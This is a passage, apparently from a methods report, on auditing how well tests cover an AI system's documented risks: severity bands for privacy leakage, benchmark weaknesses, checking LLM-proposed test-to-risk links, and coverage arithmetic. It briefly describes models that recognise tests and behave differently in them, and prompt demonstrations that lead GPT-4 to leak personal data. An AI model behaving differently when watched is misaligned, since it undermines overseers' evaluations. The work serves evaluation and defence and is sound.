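The bands are a judgment, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe them as a first calibration. They start severity 5 at 30% instead of 60% for personal data that a model memorised in training, because people whose data ended up in a training set have no awareness of the exposure, while a user who types personal data into a conversation has some. This is reasonable when users type in their own details, but less convincing when a personnel manager pastes in the addresses of 50 employees, who know no more about it than the people in the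 training data. Because the thresholds are public, a reader who disagrees can apply different ones to the same rates.

### What an average would hide

The average of 0%, 51% and 84% is 45%, but that figure doesn't show how much the leak rate varies across the three conditions. A model that leaked 45% of the time in every condition would have the same average but need a different response. An operator could remove much of the danger with GPT-4-0314 by preventing outsiders from inserting text into conversations that contain private data, but this wouldn't help with a model that leaked equally in every condition.

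A tester can also lower an average by adding easy probes. Four more probes like the baseline, each yielding 0%, would lower the average from 45% to 19% even though the model had not changed. Pooling different types of data has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found Social Security numbers the hardest type to extract, so an average over all 18 types would partly hide how easily email addresses could be extracted. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore calculate a separate rate for each type and grade by the worst result.

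Grading by the worst result has the opposite weakness. Every extra probe is another chance to find a failure, so more thorough auditors will tend to give lower grades. Grades from two audits are comparable only if the auditors used similar probes, which is a good reason to publish the separate rates beside the grade.

The grade also leaves out whatever the auditor did not test. The version of the Eticas taxonomy used here lists three mechanisms for leaking personal data: disclosure from the conversation, memorisation, and contamination, in which one customer's data reaches another. Eticas had designed tests for the first two but not for contamination. It keeps contamination in the taxonomy as an *empty slot*, an entry with no test beside it. A matrix with a single yes-or-no cell for "personal data" would have shown the whole risk as covered. The current version of the taxonomy has a second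 empty slot under the same risk, for attackers who extract the operator's hidden instructions to the model.

An empty slot may mean that nobody knows how to test a mechanism, or only that this auditor has not tested it. Leakage between customers is testable, but often only on the complete system. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) examined systems in which several customers share one store of documents. The search software picks the documents most relevant to a question, regardless of who owns them. 98–100% of their probes exposed another customer's data when the system had no access check, and none did when it had one. The check sits outside the language model, so a test of the model alone could not have detected the difference.

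The leak can also take other forms. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) covers AI agents that carry private context from one task into the next, such as a customer service agent that mentions one customer's support ticket to another. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes faults in the serving software, including caches (stores of recent results) that fail to keep customers' entries apart. For this slot, a trace link has to identify the model version, the software around the model, and the operator's configuration.

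### When a test counts for a risk

A test is evidence about a risk if it measures that risk under conditions like those of real use, against a stated threshold. Each of these requirements is easy to get wrong, and privacy tests offer good examples.

A scoring rule can miss most of the violations a test is meant to detect. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) gave eleven models profiles of fictional people, along with limits on how precisely the models could mention one attribute. For example, a model might be allowed to name a person's country but not their state or city. On average, the models broke the limit in about 10% of the cases where they could have done so. The usual way to score such a test is to search the answer for the exact private detail, and that search missed more than 80% of the violations. One model, forbidden to reveal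 a person's occupation, wrote that the person designs and implements "individualized education programs", which tells the reader that the person is a special-education teacher without using those words.

Fujita and colleagues instead had language models judge whether a disclosure was too specific, using a fixed hierarchy of places, ages, ethnicities and jobs. On 289 human-labelled answers, this method scored between 57 and 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the exact search scored 29. The method is still far from reliable on any single answer.

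A metric can also count something other than the named harm. In their separate test of memorisation, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4 the names and email addresses of five Enron employees and asked for the address of a sixth. It was right 48% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the examples did not reveal the company's domain. They suggest that the right domain helps the model retrieve memorised addresses. However, some of the correct answers may be guesses, since five addresses from one company are often enough to work out another. Testing the model on addresses that follow the same pattern but were never in the training data would help to separate memory from guesswork. The distinction affects the verdict because 48% is well inside the top severity band that Eticas uses for memorised data.

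The conditions of a test can affect the result more than the choice of model. When Fujita and colleagues completely banned models from revealing a person's occupation, the violation rate was 0.2% for recommending productivity habits and 68.7% for describing the person's professional background. The overall rates of the eleven models ranged only from 6.5% to 13.2%. A tester could therefore produce an alarming or a reassuring figure for the same model just by choosing the tasks.

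The length of the test conversation also matters. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports a test with 4,410 dialogues between pairs of AI agents. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, leakage was up to three times as high after six turns as after one. A test that stops at the first answer could badly understate the risk for an agent that negotiates or corresponds on someone's behalf.

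Khlaaf proposes that developers describe the specific circumstances in which a system should work properly, which the automated driving industry calls an *operational design domain*. Assessors then judge hazards against that description. Without one, Khlaaf argues, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess. In the Eticas example, the 84% is relevant to an assistant that reads messages from strangers alongside private records, since a stranger could plant the demonstrations, but much less relevant to a private chat in which only one person writes.

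Even realistic conditions may not be enough if the model can tell that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that recent models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. Repeating the same test does not solve this, because every run contains the same clues. A harmful answer in a test still proves that the model can give one, but the absence of harmful answers becomes weaker evidence about how the model behaves in use.

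Testers should set the threshold before they see the result, or they can choose one that the model happens to meet. The threshold should also reflect how often people will trigger the failure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those seeking sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.93%. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives about one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs.) The threshold should also account for severity, which this calculation ignores, because one bad answer to a suicidal teenager may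 matter more than 900 explicit stories.

### How existing benchmarks measure up

A *benchmark* is a published set of test items with a scoring method, and it is the most common kind of executable test. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety and recorded how each one works.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
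| Scores mainly or only by the proportion of passes or failures | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| States its blind spots explicitly | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

The 81% is less of a problem for this purpose, because a test of a documented risk has to start from a known risk, though it means that benchmarks will seldom reveal risks missing from the list. The 38% is a bigger problem, because for the other benchmarks an auditor has to work out unaided whether "toxicity" or "harm" means the same thing in the test as in the law or safety framework that named the risk. Severity gets little attention, and only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade it give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand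 and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, along with 196 precautions, all compiled from the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, then awards points for precautions that reduce either. For instance, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune a model until it passes, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting repeated runs cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points.

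McGregor and colleagues convert the points to a scale from 0 to 100 in five areas: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility. All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one area. Sixteen had no precaution against defining their task too broadly to cover properly. This is a particular danger when an auditor links a test to a large category such as "privacy".

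The privacy part of *DecodingTrust*, which supplied the data for the Eticas example, has an average BenchRisk score of 28, with 21 for consistency and 0 for longevity. These scores do not show that the 84% is wrong, because BenchRisk counts precautions, not errors. The zero for longevity means the benchmark has no recognised protection against developers training on its questions or tuning their models to pass. A newer model's good result on the same questions would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Since developers would tune a model to do better, the bad result for GPT-4-0314 still stands.

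A secret test lasts longer than a public one, but outsiders cannot check whether it measures the named risk. For example, the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scores 52 for longevity, while the public version scores 9. One compromise is to publish the procedure, the scoring rule and some sample items, while an independent body keeps the remaining items and runs them on request. The test would still be executable as long as others could get access on fair terms.

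BenchRisk's scores rest on expert opinion. When five of the paper's authors independently scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, so a difference of a few points between two benchmarks means little. AILuminate, which scored highest with an average of 74, shares an author with BenchRisk.

### Risks that no model test can settle

For some documented risks, such as copyright infringement, even an excellent test of the model would answer only a small part of the question. A count of copied passages is not enough to determine whether a model has infringed, and the cost depends on many other factors. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a rough estimate of what copyright claims might cost a medium-sized platform in a year.

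| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate in a benchmark (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that attempt this kind of attack | 1% |
| Share of failures that lead to legal action | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
| Average damages | $31,591 |

Multiplying these gives an expected cost of about $14,000. Only the failure rate comes from a model test. If ten times as many failures led to legal action, the expected cost would be ten times as high, with no change in the test result. Yu and colleagues offer the estimate as an illustration, not a forecast, and calculate that less favourable assumptions could raise it a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

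Energy use requires a different method. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assign environmental harm to *lifecycle analysis*, which adds up a system's consumption and emissions. An engineer can measure the electricity a server uses to answer a query, but the total also depends on the hardware, the number of queries, the source of the electricity and the energy used in training, none of which can be found by prompting the system.

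Effects on jobs are even further from what a model test can measure. A test might show that a model does a bookkeeper's routine work to a professional standard, but whether bookkeepers then lose their jobs depends on prices, employers' decisions and whether cheaper bookkeeping creates more demand for it. The evidence will come from several years of employment and wage data, and economists will have to separate the effect of AI from other influences.

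Safety engineers do not treat such cases as failures of verification. NASA accepts four methods for confirming that a system meets its requirements: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. The European space standards body, ECSS (2010), has separate report types for tests, analyses, reviews of a design and inspections. For AI systems, monitoring after release should also count as a verification method, because some faults, such as a cache that mixes up two customers, may appear only in operation.

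An auditor should therefore record "no test" and "no evidence" separately. The table shows one possible way to record the risks discussed here, with a column for each kind of evidence.

| Risk or mechanism | Executable test of the model | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of personal data from a conversation | Available | Review of who can add text to the conversation |
| Leakage between customers | Not sufficient alone | Test of the whole system, inspection of access checks, monitoring |
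| Copyright infringement | Partial: rate of copying | Legal analysis |
| Energy use | None | Lifecycle analysis |
| Job losses | None; tests of work tasks are one input | Employment and wage data |

In a real audit, the last column would name a particular document or state that the auditor found none. The other evidence also needs its own standard, such as requiring a named method, a responsible person, a date and the version of the system it applies to. Otherwise, a developer could fill the column by saying it had consulted experts.

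## Linking existing tests to risks and checking the links

Once the risks are specific enough to test, an auditor has to find the existing tests and decide which risks each one measures. A false link hides a coverage gap by filling a row that should be empty, while a missed link leads the auditor to report a gap that doesn't exist. Software engineers can often tolerate false links because somebody deletes them later. Errors matter more in an audit that ends in a coverage rate, so its author needs to know how common both kinds are.

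### Making an inventory of tests

An inventory usually has to combine several sources, because each leaves out something different. A public registry such as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a reasonable place to start, though it lists governance software alongside tests that can be run on a model. Test tools such as the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework Inspect show which tests already exist as working code. System cards show which tests developers choose to report, including internal ones that outsiders can't obtain, but an inventory drawn only from system cards will miss any public test that developers don't report.

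Each entry should give the test's name, version, and scoring rule, who can access it, what it examines, and whether anyone has run it. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard that connects requirements in the EU's AI Act to benchmarks. The tool scores 12 requirements this way, but the published runs, on four small open models, covered only five because the researchers lacked the computing power for the rest. The privacy check scans 230 documents and does not depend on the model. A matrix that listed all 12 connections as completed tests of a model would be wrong about most of them.

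The auditor also has to decide what counts as one test. A large benchmark may contain a few questions about nerve agents among thousands on other subjects. Even if each of those questions is relevant, together they count as a test of chemical weapons risk only if someone scores them separately against a threshold.

### Assigning the links

The traditional way to assign links is expert coding, in which two or more people read each test and each risk, apply a written rule, and discuss their disagreements. The rule matters more than the number of people, and it must exclude loose links, such as one from a virology quiz to biological weapons. A suitable rule is to link a test to a risk only if a bad result would be a reason to think the model poses that risk through the mechanism in question.

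It can help to link a narrow benchmark to a broad legal category in two steps. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) linked 19 public benchmarks to the four default risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They first linked each benchmark to specific harms, using the MIT repository, and then linked the harms to the four risks. A critic can accept one step and reject the other, which is harder when a set of prompts is linked directly to "loss of control". Emmerson and colleagues kept only the benchmarks they judged to give the clearest evidence, and they acknowledge that other experts might choose differently.

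Expert coding is slow because there are so many pairs to check. For example, 50 risks and 300 tests make 15,000 possible pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A language model can read every pair in a few hours, but it also makes mistakes. In most recent projects, either the model proposes links and people check them, or people label a sample of pairs to measure the model's errors.

### Measuring agreement

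Suppose an expert and a model each judge the same 100 pairs of a test and a risk.

| | Expert: link | Expert: no link |
|---|---|---|
| Model: link | 16 | 9 |
| Model: no link | 4 | 71 |

*Precision* is the share of the model's links that are correct, here 16 of 25, or 64%. *Recall* is the share of the true links that the model found, here 16 of 20, or 80%. When precision is low, wrong links can make untested risks look covered. Low recall means the model missed many true links, so risks that do have tests can appear to have none.

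The two also agree on 87 of the 100 pairs, but this figure flatters the model, since most pairs are unrelated and two people guessing "no link" most of the time would agree fairly often too. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The model labels 25% of pairs as linked and the expert labels 20%, so by chance they would agree on "link" for 5% of pairs and on "no link" for 60% ($0.75 \times 0.80$). That makes $p_e = 0.65$ and $\kappa = 0.22/0.35$, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

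Calculating precision and recall requires assuming that the expert is correct. Kappa doesn't require this assumption, but a high kappa shows only that two judges applied a rule in the same way, so they will agree on bad links if the rule is bad.

It also helps to check what a reported kappa measures. Emmerson and colleagues report values between 0.78 and 0.82, but these measure agreement between human and machine grading of answers, not whether the 19 benchmarks belong under the risks the team assigned them to.

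### How well language models recover links

The best measurements come from ordinary software, where researchers have projects with known links. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) gave language models pairs of documents and asked whether one fulfilled, tested or satisfied the other. The table shows their results on four data sets. The last column applies the rates to each full data set to show how much checking a person would still have to do.

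| Link | Possible pairs | True links | Precision | Recall | Links proposed (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement to design, NASA instrument | 1,166 | 45 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 92 (55) |
| Use case to test case, clinic software | 1,890 | 63 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 101 (42) |
| Use case to interaction diagram, clinic software | 600 | 26 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 23 (3) |
| Requirement to US health privacy rules | 10,640 | 78 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 160 (94) |

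The last row is probably the closest to linking tests to AI risks, because it connects specific statements to broad legal ones. More than half of the proposed links are false, so they can't be used unchecked. But a person would have to read only 160 pairs instead of 10,640, and would find about 66 of the 78 true links. The 12 missed links are a more serious problem for an audit than the false ones, because nobody looks at the pairs the model rejected.

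These figures come from models released in 2024. Newer models may well do better, but their sensitivity to wording is less likely to have gone away. Alturayeif and colleagues first asked whether two documents were "linked", and the model linked almost any pair that shared a subject. In early trials, adding the word "directly" to a prompt that asked whether a design fulfilled a requirement raised precision from 0.38 to 0.49 with no loss of recall. But when they gave a prompt containing the same word to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, it rejected nearly every pair and its recall fell to 0.06. A prompt that works for one model therefore needs to be checked again before anyone uses it with another.

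Examples in the prompt helped when the researchers chose them well. On the NASA data, recall was 0.58 with two random examples, one true link and one false, and 0.82 with two examples chosen to be dissimilar. Precision was almost the same.

Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, tested more recent models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on records from the Rust programming language. Given a project goal or a task description, the models had to return the five most closely related messages from a collection of 80,642 discussion messages. GPT-5.5 did best with task descriptions, where 91% of its matches were valid. With project goals, which are broader, neither model got above 73%. Risks in safety frameworks resemble the goals more than the tasks, which is another reason to split a risk into mechanisms before linking.

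Dąbrowski and colleagues don't report recall, because nobody has a complete list of the true links among so many messages. That is fair for a search tool, but recall is the most important measure for an audit, since a model could return five excellent matches every time and still miss hundreds. An auditor can therefore use such a tool to show that a test exists, but can't conclude that there is no test when the tool fails to find one.

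### Storing the links

IBM has built Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source set of tools that can store links of this kind. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools and the taxonomy of AI risks they are built around. Their central component is a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores things (such as risks, benchmarks and safeguards) and named relationships between them. According to IBM's *Concepts* page, which now calls the tool AI Atlas Nexus, the graph contains several of the lists from earlier sections, including NIST's, AIR 2024 and the MIT repository. IBM has also incorporated BenchmarkCards, a framework that researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM developed for documenting benchmarks.

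*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates which risks apply to a planned system and finds measures linked to them. The user starts by describing the system, such as a chatbot that suggests possible diagnoses to patients. Selecting a risk such as "confabulation" (stating false things with confidence) brings up its definition, its counterparts in other taxonomies, possible safeguards and any linked benchmarks. This nearly automates forward tracing, and it saves an auditor from building the database.

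The links between risks still need to be checked. The Atlas's entry on hallucination lists two related risks from other taxonomies. NIST's "confabulation" is nearly the same thing, but "overreliance", from a list by the software security organisation OWASP, concerns people who trust a model too much. A test of how often a model invents facts does not measure how readily people believe it, yet software that followed both links would mark overreliance as covered. The graph therefore needs to distinguish "same as" from "related to", and a test for one risk should count for another only when the two are linked as "same as".

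The tools can also use a language model to tag a paper or data set with risks based on its abstract or description. Finding candidates this way takes little effort, but an abstract records what a benchmark's creators hoped to measure, so the auditor still has to read some of the benchmark's items.

### Bench-2-CoP

Bench-2-CoP, which Matteo Prandi and colleagues published in 2025, applied automated linking to the EU's Code of Practice on a large scale. Emmerson and colleagues describe it as the work closest to their own. Its main result is that widely used benchmarks contain no questions about several abilities that could lead to loss of control. The paper is also a good example for learning how to check such a result, because it includes enough detail for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic.

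They began with the Code's list of 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. They then collected all 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that developers often cite in model cards. Five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each tests. They held a two-hour session on 20 practice questions to agree on their interpretation, and at least two people independently labelled about a fifth of the sample.

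| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Labelled by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exam questions | 115,700 | 317 |
| BBQ | Questions that probe for social stereotypes | 58,492 | 160 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 30 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 2,500 | 30 |
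| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 | 30 |

Prandi and colleagues tried three language models on the expert sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts. Its kappa was 0.75 for capabilities (precision 0.78, recall 0.76) and 0.82 for propensities (precision 0.85, recall 0.83). The first value is "substantial" agreement and the second "almost perfect" by a common convention. Both may slightly overstate the agreement, because the team used the same sample to choose the model and to score it. Gemini then labelled all 194,955 questions.

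It applied the label "tendency to hallucinate" to 104,640 questions and "discriminatory bias" to 56,249. Offensive cyber skills got 31, CBRN capabilities 17 and autonomy five. Three capabilities got none: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research and development. Neither did two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coordinating badly with them. (Some of the propensity counts differ between two of the study's tables, by up to about 3%, but the zeros are the same in both.)

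### What the corpus and the labels leave out

The zeros are believable because five of the six benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, puzzles and tests of common knowledge, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to find out whether a model would copy itself to another server. But the six benchmarks are a small part of what exists, and they leave out most tests that researchers designed specifically for safety, such as AIR-Bench 2024. Prandi and colleagues chose them to compare the Code with the evidence that developers cite most often, and they say that they do not claim to have covered every safety benchmark. Their conclusion that "current public benchmarks" are insufficient is broader than that sample can support.

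Emmerson and colleagues found public benchmarks for all four of the Code's risks, including loss of control. Their loss-of-control category is broad enough to include deception and power-seeking, so finding benchmarks for it does not prove that a good public test of self-replication exists. Their results do show that an empty cell in Bench-2-CoP is a reason to search further before calling it a coverage gap.

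The large numbers need at least as much scrutiny as the zeros. MMLU supplies 88,648 of the hallucination labels, about 83% of the total. Most of these questions simply ask for a fact, and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues themselves point out that this confuses not knowing a fact with making one up. A student who picks the wrong date for a battle from four options, for example, hasn't invented anything. TruthfulQA, which does try to elicit falsehoods, contributes only 738 labels. Similarly, most of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing whether a model can process several kinds of media come from MMLU and merely describe a diagram in words.

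Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, and exactly 1,852 as tests of a "tendency to deploy harmfully", meaning a tendency to use capabilities destructively. At least 1,204 questions must have both labels. It is hard to see how expert-level exam questions, such as one asking for the shortest way to push a boulder across a grid, could measure destructive tendencies. Gemini probably applied the same set of labels to almost anything difficult, although Prandi and colleagues take the count as a sign of the benchmark's foresight. Only 30 of these questions were in the expert sample.

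### Shares that look like coverage

Prandi and colleagues also combined the labels into totals for the Code's four main risks. They decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each risk, added up the label counts and divided by 194,955.

| Risk | Total labels | Reported coverage | Labels for the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulate, persuade or deceive) |
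| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evade human oversight) |

Adding labels counts a question twice if it has two of them. In BBQ, the labels that contribute to manipulation total 59,818, more than the benchmark's 58,492 questions. Counting only the most common relevant label in each benchmark rules out double counting and still leaves at least 80% of the corpus.

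The choice of components makes far more difference. Nearly all of the 88.2% comes from hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the corpus, are labeled for manipulation itself. Prandi and colleagues correctly reason that false or stereotyped content can help someone manipulate people, but a low score on a history exam is not evidence that a model can change voters' minds. The other totals have the same weakness. More than half of the CBRN total comes from the doubtful "deploy harmfully" labels, and 813 of the 844 loss-of-control labels are for "misalignment", a label given mostly to exam questions about ethical theory.

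Even with perfect labels, the share of questions about a risk would measure emphasis rather than coverage. Adding 100,000 trivia questions to the corpus would cut the share for every dangerous capability by about a third without removing any tests. Conversely, 50 well-designed self-replication tasks could cover that risk for practical purposes while making up less than 0.03% of the total.

The figure for hallucination depends on the method of averaging. The label applies to 53.7% of all questions, but Prandi and colleagues prefer 61.6%, which they get by calculating the share within each of the six benchmarks and averaging the results, so that MMLU's size doesn't dominate. Both figures come from the same labels and are reasonable measures of where benchmark writers put their effort, but neither helps to decide whether the risk has an adequate test.

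### Why rare categories are hard to validate

The kappas of 0.75 and 0.82 are weak evidence that the labels are trustworthy for the rare categories, which matter most here.

If 20 questions in a collection of 10,000 test a particular risk, a model with 76% recall finds about 15 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.2%, it also wrongly links about 20 of the other 9,980 questions to that risk. The auditor then receives about 35 links, more than half of them wrong.

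The model labels 99.75% of the questions correctly. A model that never applied the label would score higher, at 99.8%. Kappa, at about 0.54, reflects the failure better, but only if it is calculated for this category alone, because pooling the category with common ones would hide it.

Gemini's false-positive rate for the rare labels in Bench-2-CoP must have been far below 0.2%, or it would have applied each of them hundreds of times. It is still unknown how many of the 17 CBRN labels are right or how many CBRN questions Gemini missed, and the expert sample is too small to tell. If 17 of the 194,955 questions have a label, a proportional sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so there is roughly a 95% chance that the experts saw none.

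The same calculation for all 13 capabilities, using Gemini's labels and the sample from each benchmark, suggests that the sample the experts reviewed contained about 47 capability labels in total. About 34 of these would have been for processing several kinds of media, so the kappa of 0.75 mostly measures agreement about that one label, which Prandi and colleagues consider misleading. Gemini found nothing for evading oversight, self-replication or AI research, so the sample probably contained no positive examples from which to estimate recall for these three.

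### A routine for checking links

These problems are avoidable at modest cost. The routine below puts the checking effort where the errors would do most damage.

1. Write the linking rule before looking at the tests, and give each risk one example of a valid link and one near miss. For "harmful manipulation", a test that measures whether a model changes people's beliefs could be the valid link, and a factual exam the near miss.

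2. Ask two people to apply the rule independently to a sample that includes several plausible candidates for every risk. A purely random sample will be full of easy negatives. Report kappa for each risk separately, with the number of positive examples behind it, and treat a kappa based on three examples as no information.

3. Let a language model propose links for every pair, with a prompt that favours recall, and have a person read every proposal for the rare risks. In Bench-2-CoP this would have meant reading 53 questions for CBRN, offensive cyber skills and autonomy together, which is perhaps an afternoon's work.

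4. Plant known examples to measure what the model misses. An auditor could mix 50 items from a dedicated test of oversight evasion into the collection. If the model labels 45 of them, its recall for items of that kind is about 90%, and a zero elsewhere starts to mean something. If it labels ten, the zero means very little.

5. Search by hand for every risk that still has no link, using the registries, the developer's own documents and a specialist in the field. Reading 300 rejected items at random is a weak substitute, since finding no miss among them still leaves room for a miss rate of 1%, or about 1,950 questions in a collection the size of Bench-2-CoP's.

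6. Record each link with its reason, the version of the test, the people who confirmed it and, where a language model helped, the model and prompt. Check the link again when the test changes. Emmerson and colleagues reworded benchmark items or placed them in new scenarios, and a human reviewer judged that only 83% of 96 such versions still tested the original harm. For paraphrased items about manipulation, it was four out of eight.

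## Calculating coverage

Once the auditor has a fixed list of risks and a set of checked links, the calculation itself is a single division. Suppose a list has $N$ risks, and $c_i$ is 1 if risk $i$ has at least one test that meets the chosen standard and 0 if it has none. The coverage rate is then

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

The hard part is deciding what counts as one risk and what counts as a test. Copeland's *The Dangers of the Requirements Coverage Metric* raises the same problem for ordinary software. Coverage is the ratio of "what has been tested" to "what there is to test", but requirements are ideas rather than objects, and they vary in size. Any count of them is therefore partly arbitrary. An invented example shows how much coverage can change while the tests stay the same.

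### Twelve risks and four standards

A developer documents 12 risks for a new model. The auditor gives each one a severity weight of 5, 3 or 1 and looks for its tests. No risk has more than one test, so this version of the traceability matrix has a single column for tests.

| ID | Documented risk | Weight | Test | Highest standard met | Mechanisms tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Helps someone make a biological weapon | 5 | Virology quiz | Named | 0 of 4 |
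| R2 | Helps someone attack power or water systems | 5 | Private hacking tasks | Run on release | 1 of 4 |
| R3 | Evades human oversight | 5 | None | None | 0 of 4 |
| R4 | Manipulates voters | 5 | Persuasion trial on an earlier version | Targeted | 0 of 3 |
| R5 | Leaks personal data | 3 | Public extraction prompts | Repeatable | 2 of 4 |
| R6 | Discriminates between job applicants | 3 | Paired CVs, no threshold | Targeted | 0 of 2 |
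| R7 | Gives dangerous medical advice | 3 | Count of answers with a disclaimer | Named | 0 of 2 |
| R8 | Encourages emotional dependence | 3 | None | None | 0 of 1 |
| R9 | Writes explicit content where the operator forbids it | 1 | Public prompts | Repeatable | 1 of 2 |
| R10 | Insults users | 1 | Public prompts | Repeatable | 1 of 1 |
| R11 | Invents references | 1 | Private questions | Run on release | 1 of 2 |
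| R12 | Fills online forums with low-quality text | 1 | None | None | 0 of 1 |

The standards form a ladder, and a test has to meet all the lower ones before it can count at a higher one.

| Standard | What the auditor has to find | Risks | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | A document that connects some test to the risk | 9 | 75% |
| Targeted | A test whose bad result would be a reason to think the model poses the risk | 7 | 58% |
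| Run on release | A result for the released version and a stated threshold | 5 | 42% |
| Repeatable | Enough access for an outsider to run the same test | 3 | 25% |

All four rates are correct, so a developer can truthfully report "75% coverage" without naming the standard. The drop from 75% to 58% comes from R1 and R7, because a virology quiz measures only textbook knowledge and a response with a disclaimer can still give dangerous advice.

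There are precedents for counting coverage at several standards. NASA's *SA Suggested Metrics* includes both the number of hazards with completed test procedures, compared with all hazards, and the number of software-related hazards tested successfully. It also suggests counting the requirements tested successfully in the customer's environment, which would be a sensible standard to add for an AI product.

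NASA's stricter counts require a test to succeed, whereas the coverage rate here requires only that the test has been run. R5 would still be covered if its test showed that the model frequently leaks addresses.

The "run on release" standard needs a threshold because a result can rest on too little data to support any conclusion. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-Bench 2024, has prompts for all 335 risks on its list. Its published evaluation used two prompts per risk, each in four languages, or eight in total. Even if the eight were independent, a model that refused all of them could still have a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. This result could satisfy a threshold of 40% but not one of 1%.

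The same evaluation shows why the record has to specify what the testers ran. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores, but only because moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are therefore evidence about the product with its filter on, not about how either model would behave if the filter missed something.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar ladder for safeguards such as spending limits and human approval. A safeguard can be present, designed (someone has reviewed its design), observed (measurements meet thresholds fixed in advance) or verified (an independent party has checked the evidence). That party can be an outside body or a separate function inside the company with its own reporting line. "Verified" therefore requires a completed check, whereas "repeatable" requires only that an outsider could run the test. An auditor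 could add independent verification as a fifth rung, though most risks might have no test at that level yet.

Srivastava also proposes rules for updates. If evidence depends critically on the model, a major change to the model invalidates it, a minor change requires a retest and a patch requires a review. In the example, a major new version would reduce the "run on release" rate from 42% to zero on the day it came out, and the rate would recover as the developer reran its tests. Nobody has yet tried these rules in practice, but they are better than letting last year's results count indefinitely.

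### Weighting by severity

The basic rate treats an insult and a biological weapon as equal. A weighted rate gives each risk $i$ a weight $w_i$:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum w_i c_i}{\sum w_i}$$

The 12 weights add up to 36. Of the five risks with a result on the released version, one is high, one is medium and three are low, so they contribute $5 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11$, and weighted coverage is 11/36, or 31%. This is lower than the unweighted 42% because the developer has mostly tested its least serious risks.

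The weights imply that leaving one high-severity risk untested is exactly as bad as leaving five low-severity ones untested, and there is no real basis for that ratio. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of safety benchmarks that grade harm from 1 to 5, since it is often unclear whether each step represents a similar increase in harm. The choice of weights matters only moderately in this example, because any weights that keep the same order of severity give a rate between 25% and 42%. The auditor can avoid choosing weights by reporting the three groups separately: one of the four high-severity risks has a result, as do one of the four medium and three of the four low.

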